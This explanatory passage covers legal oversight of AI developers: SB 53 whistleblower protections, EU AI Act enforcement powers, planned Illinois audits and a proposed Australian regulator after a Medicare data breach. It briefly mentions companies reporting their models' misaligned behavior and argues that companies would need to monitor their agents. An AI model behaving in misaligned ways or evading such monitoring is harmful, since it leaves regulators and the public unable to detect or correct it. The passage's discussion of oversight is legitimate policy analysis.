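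California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, if their job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who notices a danger may not be protected. The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Neither law replaces the income or career an employee may lose by speaking up.

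The European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access, including to source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the market. A developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

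These powers are much stronger than an invitation that a company can withdraw. But they mainly concern models that companies offer on the European market, and it is less clear how far they reach experimental models that a company uses only internally. The articles also don't mention unannounced visits or interviews with staff. The Commission could learn a great deal about a model and still not know how hard the company had looked for problems before releasing it.

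The yearly audits that Illinois requires will begin in 2028. Until then, outsiders' access to American developers will depend mostly on what the companies agree to, unless Congress passes one of the pending bills. The Illinois audits will be most useful if auditors can choose what to examine and compare the company's reports with its internal records. If auditors only check that the company followed its own plan, the audits will have the problem Gallagher describes.

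Because of the Medicare breach, Australia is planning a new regulator that could evaluate models independently and enforce significant penalties. Companies would have to report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents by a deadline. Those that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, and it expects to introduce legislation in 2027. The review doesn't create a reporting duty or set a start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

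The effect of such a reward for disclosure would depend on when the deadline starts. A deadline that ran from the day a company discovered an incident could have shortened the last 29 days of the Medicare delay, but a company that never searched its records would never miss it. So the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents and let the regulator check that they do.
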